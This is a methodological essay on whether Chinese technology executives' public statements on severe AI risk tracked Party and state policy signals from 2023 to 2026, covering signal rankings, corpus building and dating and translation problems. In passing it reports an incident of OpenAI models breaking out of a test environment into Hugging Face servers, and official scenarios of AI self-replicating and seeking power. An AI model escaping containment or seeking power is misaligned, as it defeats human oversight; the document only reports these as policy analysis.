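# Measuring whether Chinese executives' language about AI risk followed official policy signals

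## The question and the official signals on AI risk from 2023 to 2026

The Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese state regularly publish speeches, decisions, plans and standards on artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2023 they have written more often and more bluntly about severe risk, meaning AI that escapes human control or causes harm on a catastrophic scale. Over the same period, founders and senior managers of Chinese technology companies have also begun to talk about such risks in public. The executives may have taken their cue from the leadership, and dated texts can provide some evidence of whether they did.

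The claim under test is that after Party and state leaders changed how they talked about AI risk, Chinese technology executives changed their own public language in the same direction, and by more than they would have otherwise.

An official signal is a dated public text or speech in which a Party or state body tells others what the leadership now stresses. The claim is that executives track these signals, meaning that their language moves in the direction of a signal, after it, and by more than it would have moved without it. An executive who warned about runaway AI a year before the leadership did was not tracking, and neither was one who responded to a speech about runaway AI by complaining about American chip controls. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because executives everywhere talked more about AI risk as the models improved. Suppose, using invented figures, that Chinese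 executives mention loss of control in 10 per cent of their speeches before a signal and 30 per cent after it, while executives abroad, whom the signal should not affect, go from 10 to 25 per cent. The signal could then explain only 5 of the 20 points, and even those may have another cause.

No published study seems to apply this whole test to AI executives. Specialists have, however, read the official signals closely, and a before-and-after comparison has to begin with a list of those signals, their dates and what was new in each.

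### How the leadership issues signals

China has no published scale for the authority of political texts, so specialists judge by who is speaking and how much deliberation went into the words. The working ranking below runs from 1, the most authoritative, to 5. Others could reasonably place an item one step higher or lower.

Rank 1 consists of plenum decisions and the speeches that Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, gives in his own name and allows to appear in full. A plenum is a full meeting of the Central Committee, the body of about 200 voting members that leads the Party between its five-yearly congresses. It issues a communiqué and often a long decision. Xi described the drafting process to the Fourth Plenum in October 2025, in a speech that Fujian province's drug regulator reprinted for its staff (福建省药品监督管理局, *理论学习参考*, 2026). The Politburo, the Party's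 top two dozen or so leaders, decided in January that the plenum would consider proposals for the next five-year plan. It set up a drafting group led by Xi, with Premier Li Qiang and three other senior leaders as deputies, and the Politburo's Standing Committee supervised the work. A clause on AI that remains after nine months of this process is deliberate, but it may carry little weight, since every ministry wants a place in the document.

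Rank 2 is the summary of a Politburo study session, a meeting at which an expert lectures the Politburo and Xi then speaks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes in *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十四次集体学习时强调* (2026) that such sessions can show which issues the senior leadership considers important. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum of specialists on the April 2025 session, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society described the industry concerned and the bureaucracy as two further audiences. Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026) put technology's share of sessions at roughly a quarter under the current Politburo, up from around 15 per cent between 2018 and 2023. The public normally gets a shortened version of Xi's remarks in a report by Xinhua, the state news agency.

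Rank 3 covers speeches by the premier and vice-premiers, and international declarations that the government signs. Rank 4 covers documents from ministries and regulators, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and essays without a leader's signature in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. Rank 5 covers technical standards and frameworks, which expert committees usually write under a regulator's guidance. Rank differs from legal force. A company can ignore a study session summary without immediate consequences, but the CAC can punish it for breaking a binding rule, so an executive may well follow the regulator more closely.

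The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai every July, recurs throughout the record. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026) that WAIC belongs to the city government, that the Foreign Ministry handles its international side, and that it competes with the CAC's own World Internet Conference. The rank of WAIC's keynote speaker is itself informative. Li Qiang spoke at the opening in July 2025 and warned that countries must weigh AI development against its security risks (Dawn, *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*, 2025). In July 2026, Xi attended in person for the first time. Companies also use the conference days for their own announcements, as the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI did in 2026 with its Kimi K3 model.

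### Why people repeat the exact words

According to Sheehan, people across the Chinese system use Xi's statements to advance their own aims. In a fight over a regulation or an application for a large grant, it helps to tie the project directly to his words. A quotation works better than a paraphrase, which might carry a shade of meaning that the leadership did not intend. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the 2026 conference, wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that officials and academics on stage chose their language carefully, and that companies will interpret it and may also gain from aligning with it.

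Party committees in universities, agencies and firms also spread central texts through routine study meetings, where the latest text comes first on the agenda. One meeting's reading pack, 吉首大学党委宣传部's *党委会第一议题学习资料* (2026), comes from Jishou University in Hunan. On 26 March 2026 the university's Party committee took up Xinhua's report of the study session of 30 January, followed by a Xinhua commentary on how to understand it. Although eight weeks had passed and the subject, industrial policy, was remote from the work of most of the university's departments, the committee members had the exact sentences in front of them. The drug regulator's booklet in Fujian served the same purpose.

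Published commentary also copies Xi's wording. On 24 July 2026, a week after Xi spoke at WAIC, *Qiushi*'s website ran Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), a commentary on an incident in which OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. The commentary cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of complete loss of control and closed with a long sentence on monitoring, early warning and human control, copied word for word from Xi's speech without quotation marks. A reader who did not know the speech would take the sentence for the columnist's own. The commentary also illustrates a difficulty for any test of timing, because the speech and the alarming news came within a few days of each other and either could have prompted it.

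People also choose which parts of a speech to repeat. Two days after Xi addressed the country's scientists on 8 July 2026, People's Daily Online's *Scientists vow quicker path to applications* (2026) reported leading researchers' strong support for his call to integrate scientific with industrial innovation. They were echoing the part of the speech about productivity, while Xi's passage on the dangers of AI came near the end. A test based only on whether speakers endorsed the speech would count those scientists as following a risk signal they may not have repeated, so the test should track specific phrases.

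### The record, October 2023 to November 2026

The table lists the main signals and their wording on risk. "New" means new at that rank or from that speaker, judging by the published texts and the specialists' readings of them.

| Date | Speaker or body | Rank | Risk wording | New? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Xi, Global AI Governance Initiative | 1 | AI always "under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) | New for Xi; in a 2021 ethics text |
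| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, with China's signature | 3 | Possible "catastrophic" harm; unintended issues of control | Strong, but the wording of a British-led summit |
| Jan 2024 | Li Qiang, Davos | 3 | Humans must control machines; a red line | Blunter version of the 2023 idea |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | 1 | An oversight system for AI safety | Apparently new in a plenum decision |
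| Sept 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | 5 | AI that replicates itself and competes with humans for control | Yes, first explicit scenario |
| Jan 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, Davos | 3 | Working brakes before the accelerator | New image, no new risk |
| Apr 2025 | Politburo study session | 2 | "Unprecedented" risks; monitoring, warning, emergency response | Yes, both |
| Sept 2025 | Framework 2.0 | 5 | Sudden leap in intelligence; "preventing loss of control" | Yes |
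| Jan 2026 | Politburo study session | 2; full text in June, 1 | Loss of control of technology (技术失控) | New for Xi; not about AI alone |
| May 2026 | CAC and others, guidelines on AI agents | 4 | "Operational loss of control" | Applies the term to agents |
| 8 July 2026 | Xi to the national science meetings | 1 | "Double-edged sword" effect increasingly apparent | Stronger tone; no 失控 |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi, WAIC | 1 | Forestall loss of control (防范失控); safety bottom line | Yes, for Xi on AI |
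| By Oct 2026 | Framework 3.0 | 5 | A "self-accelerating trend" in AI | Apparently |
| 16 Nov 2026 | Essay in *Qiushi* | 4 | Signs of escape from human constraint; threat to human survival | Strongest wording in so senior an outlet |

The early official signals contained a principle but little about the danger behind it. In October 2023 Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, largely as an appeal to developing countries. It stated that AI must always remain under human control. Two weeks later China joined the United States, the European Union and some two dozen other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The Declaration contains much starker language on catastrophic harm, but its drafters wrote it in English for an international audience, and a Chinese executive could not have inferred from it what Beijing wanted at home. At the World Economic Forum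 in Davos in January 2024, Li Qiang said that humans must control machines and not the other way round, and that AI development needed a red line.

The Third Plenum's decision of July 2024 has more authority but less vivid wording. In DigiChina's forum on the April 2025 session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, translate the relevant clause as a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety". The Chinese word for safety there, 安全 (anquan), also means security, and the clause names no particular risk. The highest-ranked document to name one is the AI Safety Governance Framework (rank 5), which a technical committee working under the CAC published in September 2024. It states that it cannot rule out an AI that would obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and seek power. *How China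 is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters explainer in The Straits Times, identifies this as China's first explicit scenario of a future loss of control.

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said of AI at Davos in January 2025 that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. Three months later the Politburo held its second study session on AI, after a first in 2018. Specialists in DigiChina's forum on the session disagreed about how much had changed. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called Xi's phrase about "unprecedented risks and challenges" his most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found the summary of the session strikingly similar to earlier messages. She found no mention in it of large language models, agents or artificial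 general intelligence, and noted that the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, came from an older school of computer vision. Wagner and Zhou took a middle position. They noted that the leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual for a document of this kind. But Xi had named no concrete danger, and they judged that he was reinforcing the existing line rather than changing it.

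That middle reading fits the text best. Most of the summary concerns capability. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, Xi first calls AI a strategic technology, then turns to China's shortcomings in basic theory and core technologies. The summary's lasting contribution on risk was a phrase listing three measures: technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Wagner and Zhou found that the phrase was new, although the 2021 ethics guidelines and a national emergency plan of February 2025 contain similar mechanisms. Xi used it again in January 2026 and in Shanghai in July 2026, and used a shortened form on 8 July. The phrase is a good tracer because it is specific enough that an executive is unlikely to arrive at it by chance.

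Version 2.0 of the Framework, released in September 2025, made the scenario more specific: AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquire resources and seek power. It also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to the Reuters explainer, an expert writing later on the CAC's website interpreted this principle as a guard against risks to human survival and development.

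The signals of 2026 came closer together and from more senior levels. Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, lectured at the 30 January study session on "future industries", a policy term for emerging fields such as fusion and quantum computing. The English report, Xinhua's *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026), led with comparative advantage and industrial breakthroughs. In the full speech, which the Party published as *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (Xi, 2026), Xi called for early action against loss of control of technology, breaches of ethics and abuse of data, in that order. The full speech appeared only in the 1 June issue of *Qiushi*, as 人民日报's *加快前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026) records. The phrase can therefore be dated to January only if it was in the January summary; otherwise, no outsider could have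 followed it before June.

In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, which suggests that the term refers more to an engineering fault than to an AI rebelling.

Xi then gave two speeches within nine days. On 8 July he spoke to China's leading scientists in Beijing (Xi 2026, *在国家科学技术奖励大会、两院院士大会、中国科协第十一次全国代表大会上的讲话*). He said that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly apparent. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described the change of tone as one from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". One adverbial phrase is weak evidence for that reading. The passage is the last of six points, after research organisation, industry, young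 talent, funding and evaluation, and 失控 (shikong), the Chinese term for loss of control, does not appear in the speech.

In the speech of 17 July, Xi (2026), *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, risk was now the second of four points. Xi asked governments to take seriously the "inherent and secondary" risks of AI, repeated the list of monitoring, warning and emergency response, and restated the 2023 formula on human control. In his closing passage he added that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures to prevent loss of control must improve. The Chinese text has 筑牢安全底线, literally "build the safety bottom line firmly", and 底线 (dixian, "bottom line") is a stock term of Party security language. The official English version translates this as "strengthen the line of security", so searching it for "bottom line" finds nothing.

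In DigiChina's forum on the Shanghai speech, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group read the two July speeches together as a subtle but meaningful shift in posture. Leaders used to mention safety at the bottom of their remarks or only out of duty. She attributed the shift to Chinese models coming close to the frontier, which made the dangers less remote and gave Beijing a reason to show foreign audiences that it shared their concerns. If she is right, the models' progress gave the leadership and the executives the same reason to change their language in 2026.

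Official messages in the autumn were mixed. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could threaten China's critical information infrastructure. He too called for stronger AI security, by which he meant protection against foreigners. By early October Beijing had released a new version of the Framework. The newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) highlighted its warning that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". The phrase suggests AI that speeds up its own development, which goes further than the single sudden leap described in version 2.0, but a few translated words in a column are weak evidence of what changed between versions.

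The starkest text was Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, published in *Qiushi* on 16 November. After discussing deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, the essay turns to risks it calls "more alarming". It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports Sheehan's view that this is the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also notes that some may read the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for a slowdown. The essay appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, with AI on the agenda.

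There is some evidence that the sentence on survival was deliberate. On 27 November, after the meeting, the journal's website, 求是网, reissued the opening part of the essay as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). The editors dropped the proposed remedies but kept that sentence unchanged. In the original essay, Qing Yuan had taken the central remedy on risk verbatim from Xi's Shanghai speech, again without quotation marks. The author therefore kept to Xi's words on how to respond to the danger but went well beyond them in describing it.

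### Which signal came first

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, wrote in DigiChina's forum on the Shanghai speech that Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI came in July 2026. The published texts support her claim. The April 2025 summary mentions "unprecedented" risks and keeping AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", a phrase that goes back to the 2018 session. In January 2026 Xi used 失控 ("loss of control") about technology in general, as Arcesati points out, and on 8 July he spoke about AI without using the word.

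Her qualifier "known" is warranted, though, because an older speech that uses the word could still surface. Until 2026, Xi made his fullest remarks on AI in study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries of them. The January speech took four months to appear in full.

The judgement also covers only one man's use of one word. Version 1.0 of the Framework had discussed AI escaping control almost two years earlier, and version 2.0 had made preventing it a principle. Sheehan believes that the phrase "under human control" first appeared in the 2021 "Ethical Norms for New Generation AI", written by an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology under the Tsinghua University dean Xue Lan. It reached Xi's initiative two years later. Sheehan also traces "inherent and secondary risks" to version 2.0 of the Framework, ten months before Xi used it in Shanghai. In these cases the wording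 passed from specialists to Xi before anyone below him could copy it from him. Some of the wording may have come from abroad. Singer noted that Xi's description of AI as a "global public good" in April 2025 matched a statement that an international group of scientists had issued in Venice the year before.

This complicates the simple picture in which top leaders speak and everyone else repeats them. The date of the first signal also depends on the phrase. Human control first appeared in October 2023, or in 2021 if an expert committee counts. An explicit loss-of-control scenario first appeared in September 2024, and Xi first referred to loss of control of AI on 17 July 2026. Human survival appeared on the CAC's website before it reached the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, in November 2026. A single search term cannot capture all of these signals, because 失控 is absent from the *Qiushi* essay,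 the most alarming text in the record.

An executive who first spoke of AI loss of control in March 2026 would have done so six months after version 2.0 of the Framework but four months before Xi's speech in Shanghai. A researcher who chooses the phrase and the official text before reading executives' statements can't later pick whichever date supports the claim.

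## Collecting what executives have said

Researchers should choose speakers as carefully as they choose phrases. To build a corpus, the defined collection of texts they will code and count, they should first list firms, then identify the people who run them, and only then collect what those people said. Searching for Chinese executives who warn about AI will turn up some, but it can't show how many of their colleagues stayed silent, or how often the same people talked about AI without mentioning danger.

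### Firms and people

A workable list has ten firms: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group among the large companies, and DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Moonshot and MiniMax among the younger ones. All ten build their own large language models. The list leaves out some firms that matter, such as the start-up StepFun. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on that year's WAIC, reports that StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo signed a scientists' warning about AI escaping human control. A researcher could reasonably include StepFun from the start, but adding firms after finding such statements would bias the sample toward executives who have spoken about risk.

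Within each firm, founders, chief executives and chief scientists form the core group. Other senior managers form a wider group for separate analysis. This wider group includes Ni Xingjun, a senior vice-president of Ant. According to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), he claimed in December 2023 that nearly 20 per cent of the company's large-model technical staff worked on ethics.

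The collection should exclude former executives, although some of them are among the most outspoken people in Chinese AI. In March 2024, Zhang Hongjiang, once chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, called for at least 10 or 15 per cent of AI research money to go to safety, citing the possibility of human extinction. By then he was founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, was a dean at Tsinghua University. Counting either man would make Chinese executives look more worried about AI than they are.

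Tang Jie is harder to classify because he is both Zhipu's chief scientist and a Tsinghua professor. He belongs in the core group, but his entries should show both posts because he may have been speaking as an academic. Every entry should record the speaker's role on the day of the statement.

The firms also enter the record at different times, with DeepSeek and Moonshot dating only from 2023. If the founders of young companies talk about risk more than Baidu's management does, the average will rise as those founders enter the record, even if nobody has changed their language. Comparing each person with their own earlier statements avoids this problem.

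### The denominator

The researcher has to collect every public statement the executives made about AI, including those that don't mention risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the people on the list made 40 such statements in the year before a signal, 6 of which mentioned severe risk, and 120 in the following year, 12 of which mentioned it. A collection of only the risk quotations would show that warnings had doubled, but the share of statements containing one fell from 15 to 10 per cent. The number of warnings rose because the executives talked more about AI overall.

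Existing collections don't do this because they were made for other purposes. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, updated in October 2026, gathers statements that show Chinese willingness to cooperate on AI. It quotes leaders, diplomats, official bodies and academics, but no serving company executive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, summarises what each company's leadership has said about extreme risk but leaves out their other statements about AI. Both are useful for finding leads, but neither can be used to calculate a percentage.

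A typical entry for the denominator is a September 2025 speech by Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank, quotes him as calling artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person, a certainty (AGI已是确定性事件), and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. The quoted words contain no warning, but the quotation omits text in two places, so a coder needs to read the whole speech before recording that it doesn't mention risk.

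Nobody can collect everything that an executive such as Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, says in a year. A practical rule is to take every statement from a fixed set of occasions, such as earnings calls, WAIC, the World Internet Conference and each company's own annual event, and add a random sample of interviews. The search should combine the person's name with "AI" or "large model" and never with "loss of control", because searching for risk terms would inflate the share of risk talk. WAIC 2025 had more than 100 smaller forums, and Concordia AI counted 16 of them as safety and governance forums. Collecting only from those 16 would inflate the share in the same way.

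Some people on the list will have almost no entries because, like DeepSeek's chief executive Liang Wenfeng, they rarely speak in public. The Future of Life Institute's *Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), an evidence sheet for an earlier edition of the index, cites a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to deal with the media without approval. A month in which Liang said nothing about AI should count as missing rather than zero, because a zero would mean that he spoke about AI and chose not to mention risk.

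### Comparing the sources

The kinds of text in which executives' words appear differ mainly in how much say the executive had over the wording.

| Source | Who writes it | How often | Main readers | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference speech | The executive and speechwriters; organisers often edit the published text | Several a year for a well-known founder | Officials, customers, press | No set content |
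| Interview | The executive answers; a journalist selects and edits | Irregular, often around a launch | General public, investors, recruits | No set content |
| Shareholder letter | The chair or chief executive, with investor-relations staff | Usually once a year | Shareholders | Optional, but must not mislead |
| Earnings call | Staff draft the opening remarks; executives answer questions live | Quarterly at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | Financial analysts | Optional, but must not mislead |
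| Annual report | Lawyers, finance staff and the board | Once a year | Investors, regulators | Hong Kong: the principal risks; US Form 20-F: risk factors |
| Hong Kong prospectus | The company, its banks and lawyers | Once, at listing | Prospective investors, the exchange | Enough to judge the company; directors answer for false statements |

Speeches and live answers are the best evidence that executives' language followed policy signals, because the speaker was free not to mention risk. A sentence about runaway AI in a prospectus is weaker evidence, since lawyers may have added it to protect the directors, and companies tend to repeat such wording from year to year.

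The filings of Zhipu and MiniMax also predate Xi's speeches of July 2026, the most important signal in the record. Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so each has only a prospectus from around the turn of the year and an annual report for 2025, which was due by the end of April. Their next annual reports aren't due until April 2027, and until then their filings offer very little evidence about the effect of the speeches. The available filings also differ by company. Alibaba and Baidu file in both Hong Kong and the United States, Huawei publishes an annual report although its shares don't trade, and ByteDance and DeepSeek have no listed shares and aren't required to publish one.

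The audience matters even within one kind of source. China Daily's *Baidu CEO* (2023) reports that on 18 May 2023 Robin Li told an industry congress in Tianjin that the greatest danger to humanity was stagnation and a lack of invention, not the uncertainty that innovation brings. Less than six weeks later in Qufu, at an event of the Cyberspace Administration's World Internet Conference, he called for legal frameworks and ethical standards and said it was important to prioritise risk prevention, according to China Daily's *Building secure, trusted AI* (2023). Li may have changed his mind or simply matched his remarks to his hosts, and one speech at each venue is not enough to tell which. Comparing speeches given at the same venue over time would be safer.

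The speaker's job has a similar effect. In spring 2026, a writer for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, toured DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and other firms with a group of Western specialists. The writer's account, *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, reports that researchers valued open-source release for practical reasons, while policy and communications staff described it in terms close to the official position. Technicians at Moonshot called AI safety research "overrated". These remarks are weak evidence of what the firms believe, because the visitors met only a few people at each company and their hosts were trying to make a good impression. The corpus should leave the remarks out because they were made in private and the claim being tested concerns public language.

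### Six statements on severe risk

The entries below show how each statement would be recorded. They are examples found by searching for warnings, so their number can't be used to estimate how common such warnings are.

| Speaker and role | Spoken or signed | Published | Venue | Audience | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Peng (张鹏), founder and chief executive, Zhipu | 10–11 Mar 2024 | By 17 Mar 2024 | International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing | Scientists, officials, chief executives | English and Chinese |
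| Li Hang (李航), head of research, ByteDance; in a personal capacity | 10–11 Mar 2024 | By 17 Mar 2024 | As above | As above | English and Chinese |
| Tang Jie (唐杰), chief scientist, Zhipu; professor, Tsinghua | 5–8 Sept 2024 | By 18 Sept 2024 | International Dialogues, Venice | Scientists, foreign policymakers | English and Chinese |
| Zhu Yibo (朱亦博), co-founder, StepFun | 22–25 July 2025 | Late July 2025 | International Dialogues, Shanghai | Scientists, officials, executives | English and Chinese |
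| Zhang Peng, chief executive, Zhipu | Oct 2025, day unknown | 22 Oct 2025 | Online open letter | International public | English |
| Chen Deli, researcher, DeepSeek | 7 Nov 2025 (inferred) | Nov 2025 | World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | Officials, industry, press | Chinese |

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists to agree on joint warnings. Of their statements, the one from Venice has the plainest wording on loss of control. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), a Chinese summary posted by Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, states that misuse or loss of control (滥用或失控) of AI systems could have catastrophic consequences (灾难性后果) for all humanity. Tang Jie signed the Venice statement in the same month that version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out.

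The open letter of October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably". The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* names Zhang Peng among the company executives who signed. According to the institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), he was the only leader to sign among the eight American and Chinese companies it checked, and nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud had signed. The institute organised the letter and gives companies credit for signing it, but a list of names is easy to verify.

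People can sign an open letter after its release, so the letter's date, 22 October, may not be when Zhang decided to sign. Three weeks before that date, at the launch of Zhipu's GLM-4.6 model, he told reporters that superintelligence was too vague an idea to attach to a timeline. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* reported that he thought AI might exceed people in some respects by 2030 but fall short in many others. The two positions are compatible, but a collection limited to warnings would include the letter and omit his remarks to reporters.

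Chen Deli is a borderline case for two reasons. He is a researcher, so he falls outside the core group, and his warning was about jobs. He said that people would eventually be completely freed from work and that this would "shake society to its core". The person running the study must define severe risk before reading his remarks, since the definition determines whether they count. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 sheet gives the date of his remarks as "on Friday", and the 2026 index repeats the phrase eight months later. The World Internet Conference met in Wuzhen from 6 to 9 November 2025, so the Friday was almost certainly the 7th.

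Only three of the six entries come from core people at the ten firms, and all three are from Zhipu. All six predate 2026, so none can be a response to that year's speeches. Five are signatures on texts that a group or another organisation drafted, which seriously limits a test that depends on wording.

### Whose words were they? The Beijing statement of March 2024

The March 2024 meeting shows why signatures need to be interpreted carefully. Twenty-four people signed a statement setting five red lines that AI should not cross: replicating or improving itself autonomously, seeking power, assisting weapons development, carrying out cyberattacks, and deceiving people. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* considered Zhang Peng's and Li Hang's signatures notable because neither had previously expressed major concern about risks from the most advanced AI. It added that the statement was not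 binding and committed neither of their companies to any specific safety measure.

The record for Zhang should list him as the speaker and Zhipu as his employer, and mark the text as one he endorsed, not as his own words. Two other signatories, Zhang Hongjiang and Zhang Ya-Qin, show why this matters. They endorsed the statement's call for more than a third of AI research funding to go to safety, but asked for much less when speaking for themselves. A signature is good evidence that someone accepts the general direction of a text, but poor evidence that they agree with any particular phrase in it. It can therefore count towards whether an executive warned of severe risk, but the statement's wording should be left out of any count of the executive's vocabulary.

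Li Hang's entry should record that he signed in a personal capacity, as *The State of AI Safety in China* notes. The organisers' own list, on the page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, gives his title as head of research at ByteDance without that note, so a researcher using only the list would wrongly attribute the warning to ByteDance. The entry should count towards Li, not his employer. He also belongs in the wider group, since a head of research is neither a founder nor a chief scientist. Company pledges should be left out of a corpus of personal statements because they have no individual speaker. This excludes Zhipu's pledge to follow the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, which no other Chinese developer of frontier models joined (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

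Attending a meeting is even weaker evidence of agreement. On the second day the scientists met Chinese officials and chief executives. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, lists Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI, among them. Lee is not on the list of signatories, and his attendance is not evidence that he agreed.

Because Zhang and Li signed the same document, their two entries are not independent. Giving both the same text number lets an analyst count two speakers but one event. The meeting ended on 11 March, and the announcement is dated 17 March. An analyst needs the signing date to judge whether an official signal could have influenced the signatories, and the publication date to judge whether the signatories could have influenced anyone else. On either date, Zhang endorsed red lines against self-replication and power-seeking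 about six months before the Framework appeared, so he can't have been following it, though he could have heard Li Qiang's Davos speech that January.

### Copies, translations and deletions

The same remarks can appear in several records. Robin Li's Tianjin speech is on a China Daily page dated 26 May 2023 and in *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC* (Ma, 2023), dated 19 May, although he spoke on 18 May. His Qufu remarks are at three web addresses, one with a different headline. Matching speaker, venue and opening sentences will catch most such duplicates.

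Misdating Zhang Peng's comments of 30 September 2025 would be a worse error, because it could change the result. A Pakistani newspaper's copy, Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025), has the correct date, but below a page header that reads 29 March 2026. The header above another copy, Reuters' *China’s Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*, reads 4 September 2026. A program that took the first date on that page would place the remark seven weeks after Xi's Shanghai speech and count it as a statement made after the signal. An Indonesian outlet's English version, VOI's *Zhipu AI China*, mistranslates ASI (artificial superintelligence) as "breast milk" in Zhang's remarks on its prospects, because the Indonesian term for breast milk has the same abbreviation.

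People can also be hard to identify by name. The Future of Life Institute writes "Peng Zhang", which a search for "Zhang Peng" may miss, while a search for 张鹏 also finds the founder of GeekPark, a Chinese technology media company. The organisers' list for the International Dialogues links only one person, the former diplomat Fu Ying, to the Shanghai statement. It omits Zhu Yibo, so his entry relies on Concordia AI's account.

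English versions can also change how strong a statement looks. The Chinese notice of the Venice meeting opens with a call to deal with the catastrophic risks (灾难性风险) that AI may bring, but the matching sentence in the English notice, Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), has only "AI risks". The English title of the Beijing statement refers to red lines, but the Chinese title, 北京AI安全国际共识, translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus". A coder working only from English would rate the Venice opening as milder than it is, and a search of Chinese titles for "red line" (红线) would miss the Beijing statement.

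Researchers should therefore analyse the Chinese original wherever one exists, and use English sources to find it. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* summarises a long conversation between Zhang Peng and the founder of Xueqiu, an investors' website. The summary shows that the interview exists, but it can't show that Zhang left out risk. Much other material is never translated or summarised in English. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter, points readers to a discussion, available only in Chinese, among the heads of AI teams at Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

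Two honest reports of the same appearance can give a coder different evidence. When Robin Li spoke in Paris in 2024, NBC Bay Area led with his view that AI smarter than humans was more than ten years away, and its report included nothing on responsibility. Yicai Global's *AI Tech Is Not Improving Fast Enough, Baidu CEO Says*, apparently on the same appearance, covered his hopes for popular AI applications and his remark that companies must develop AI in a socially responsible way.

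Published transcripts also leave out material, because organisers and company staff cut and polish them. Concordia AI's staff, who heard Li Qiang speak at WAIC in 2025, noted that he went into some topics more deeply than the official summary did, and summaries of executives' speeches can leave out detail in the same way. Where a full recording exists, as it does for that year's plenary on safety, researchers can check what the speaker said. Otherwise, they should label the entry "edited transcript" or "press summary" so that an analyst can check whether the result holds without those entries.

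Deleted posts are the hardest gap to repair. Many executives and companies publish on WeChat, which replaces a missing article with a short message that gives the reason, either deletion by the publisher or content that broke the rules. The record should include this message and any surviving copy. The Venice notice, for example, survives on Tsinghua's website as a repost of a WeChat article. Older posts have had longer to disappear, which could bias the test. If executives or censors removed alarming posts from 2023, a researcher collecting in late 2026 would find few early warnings and many recent ones, and would see a rise after the official signals even if executives had warned at the same rate throughout. Saving every page on the day of collection protects against later deletions. For earlier years, the best available check is to compare today's pages with archived copies from the time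 and work out how many are missing.

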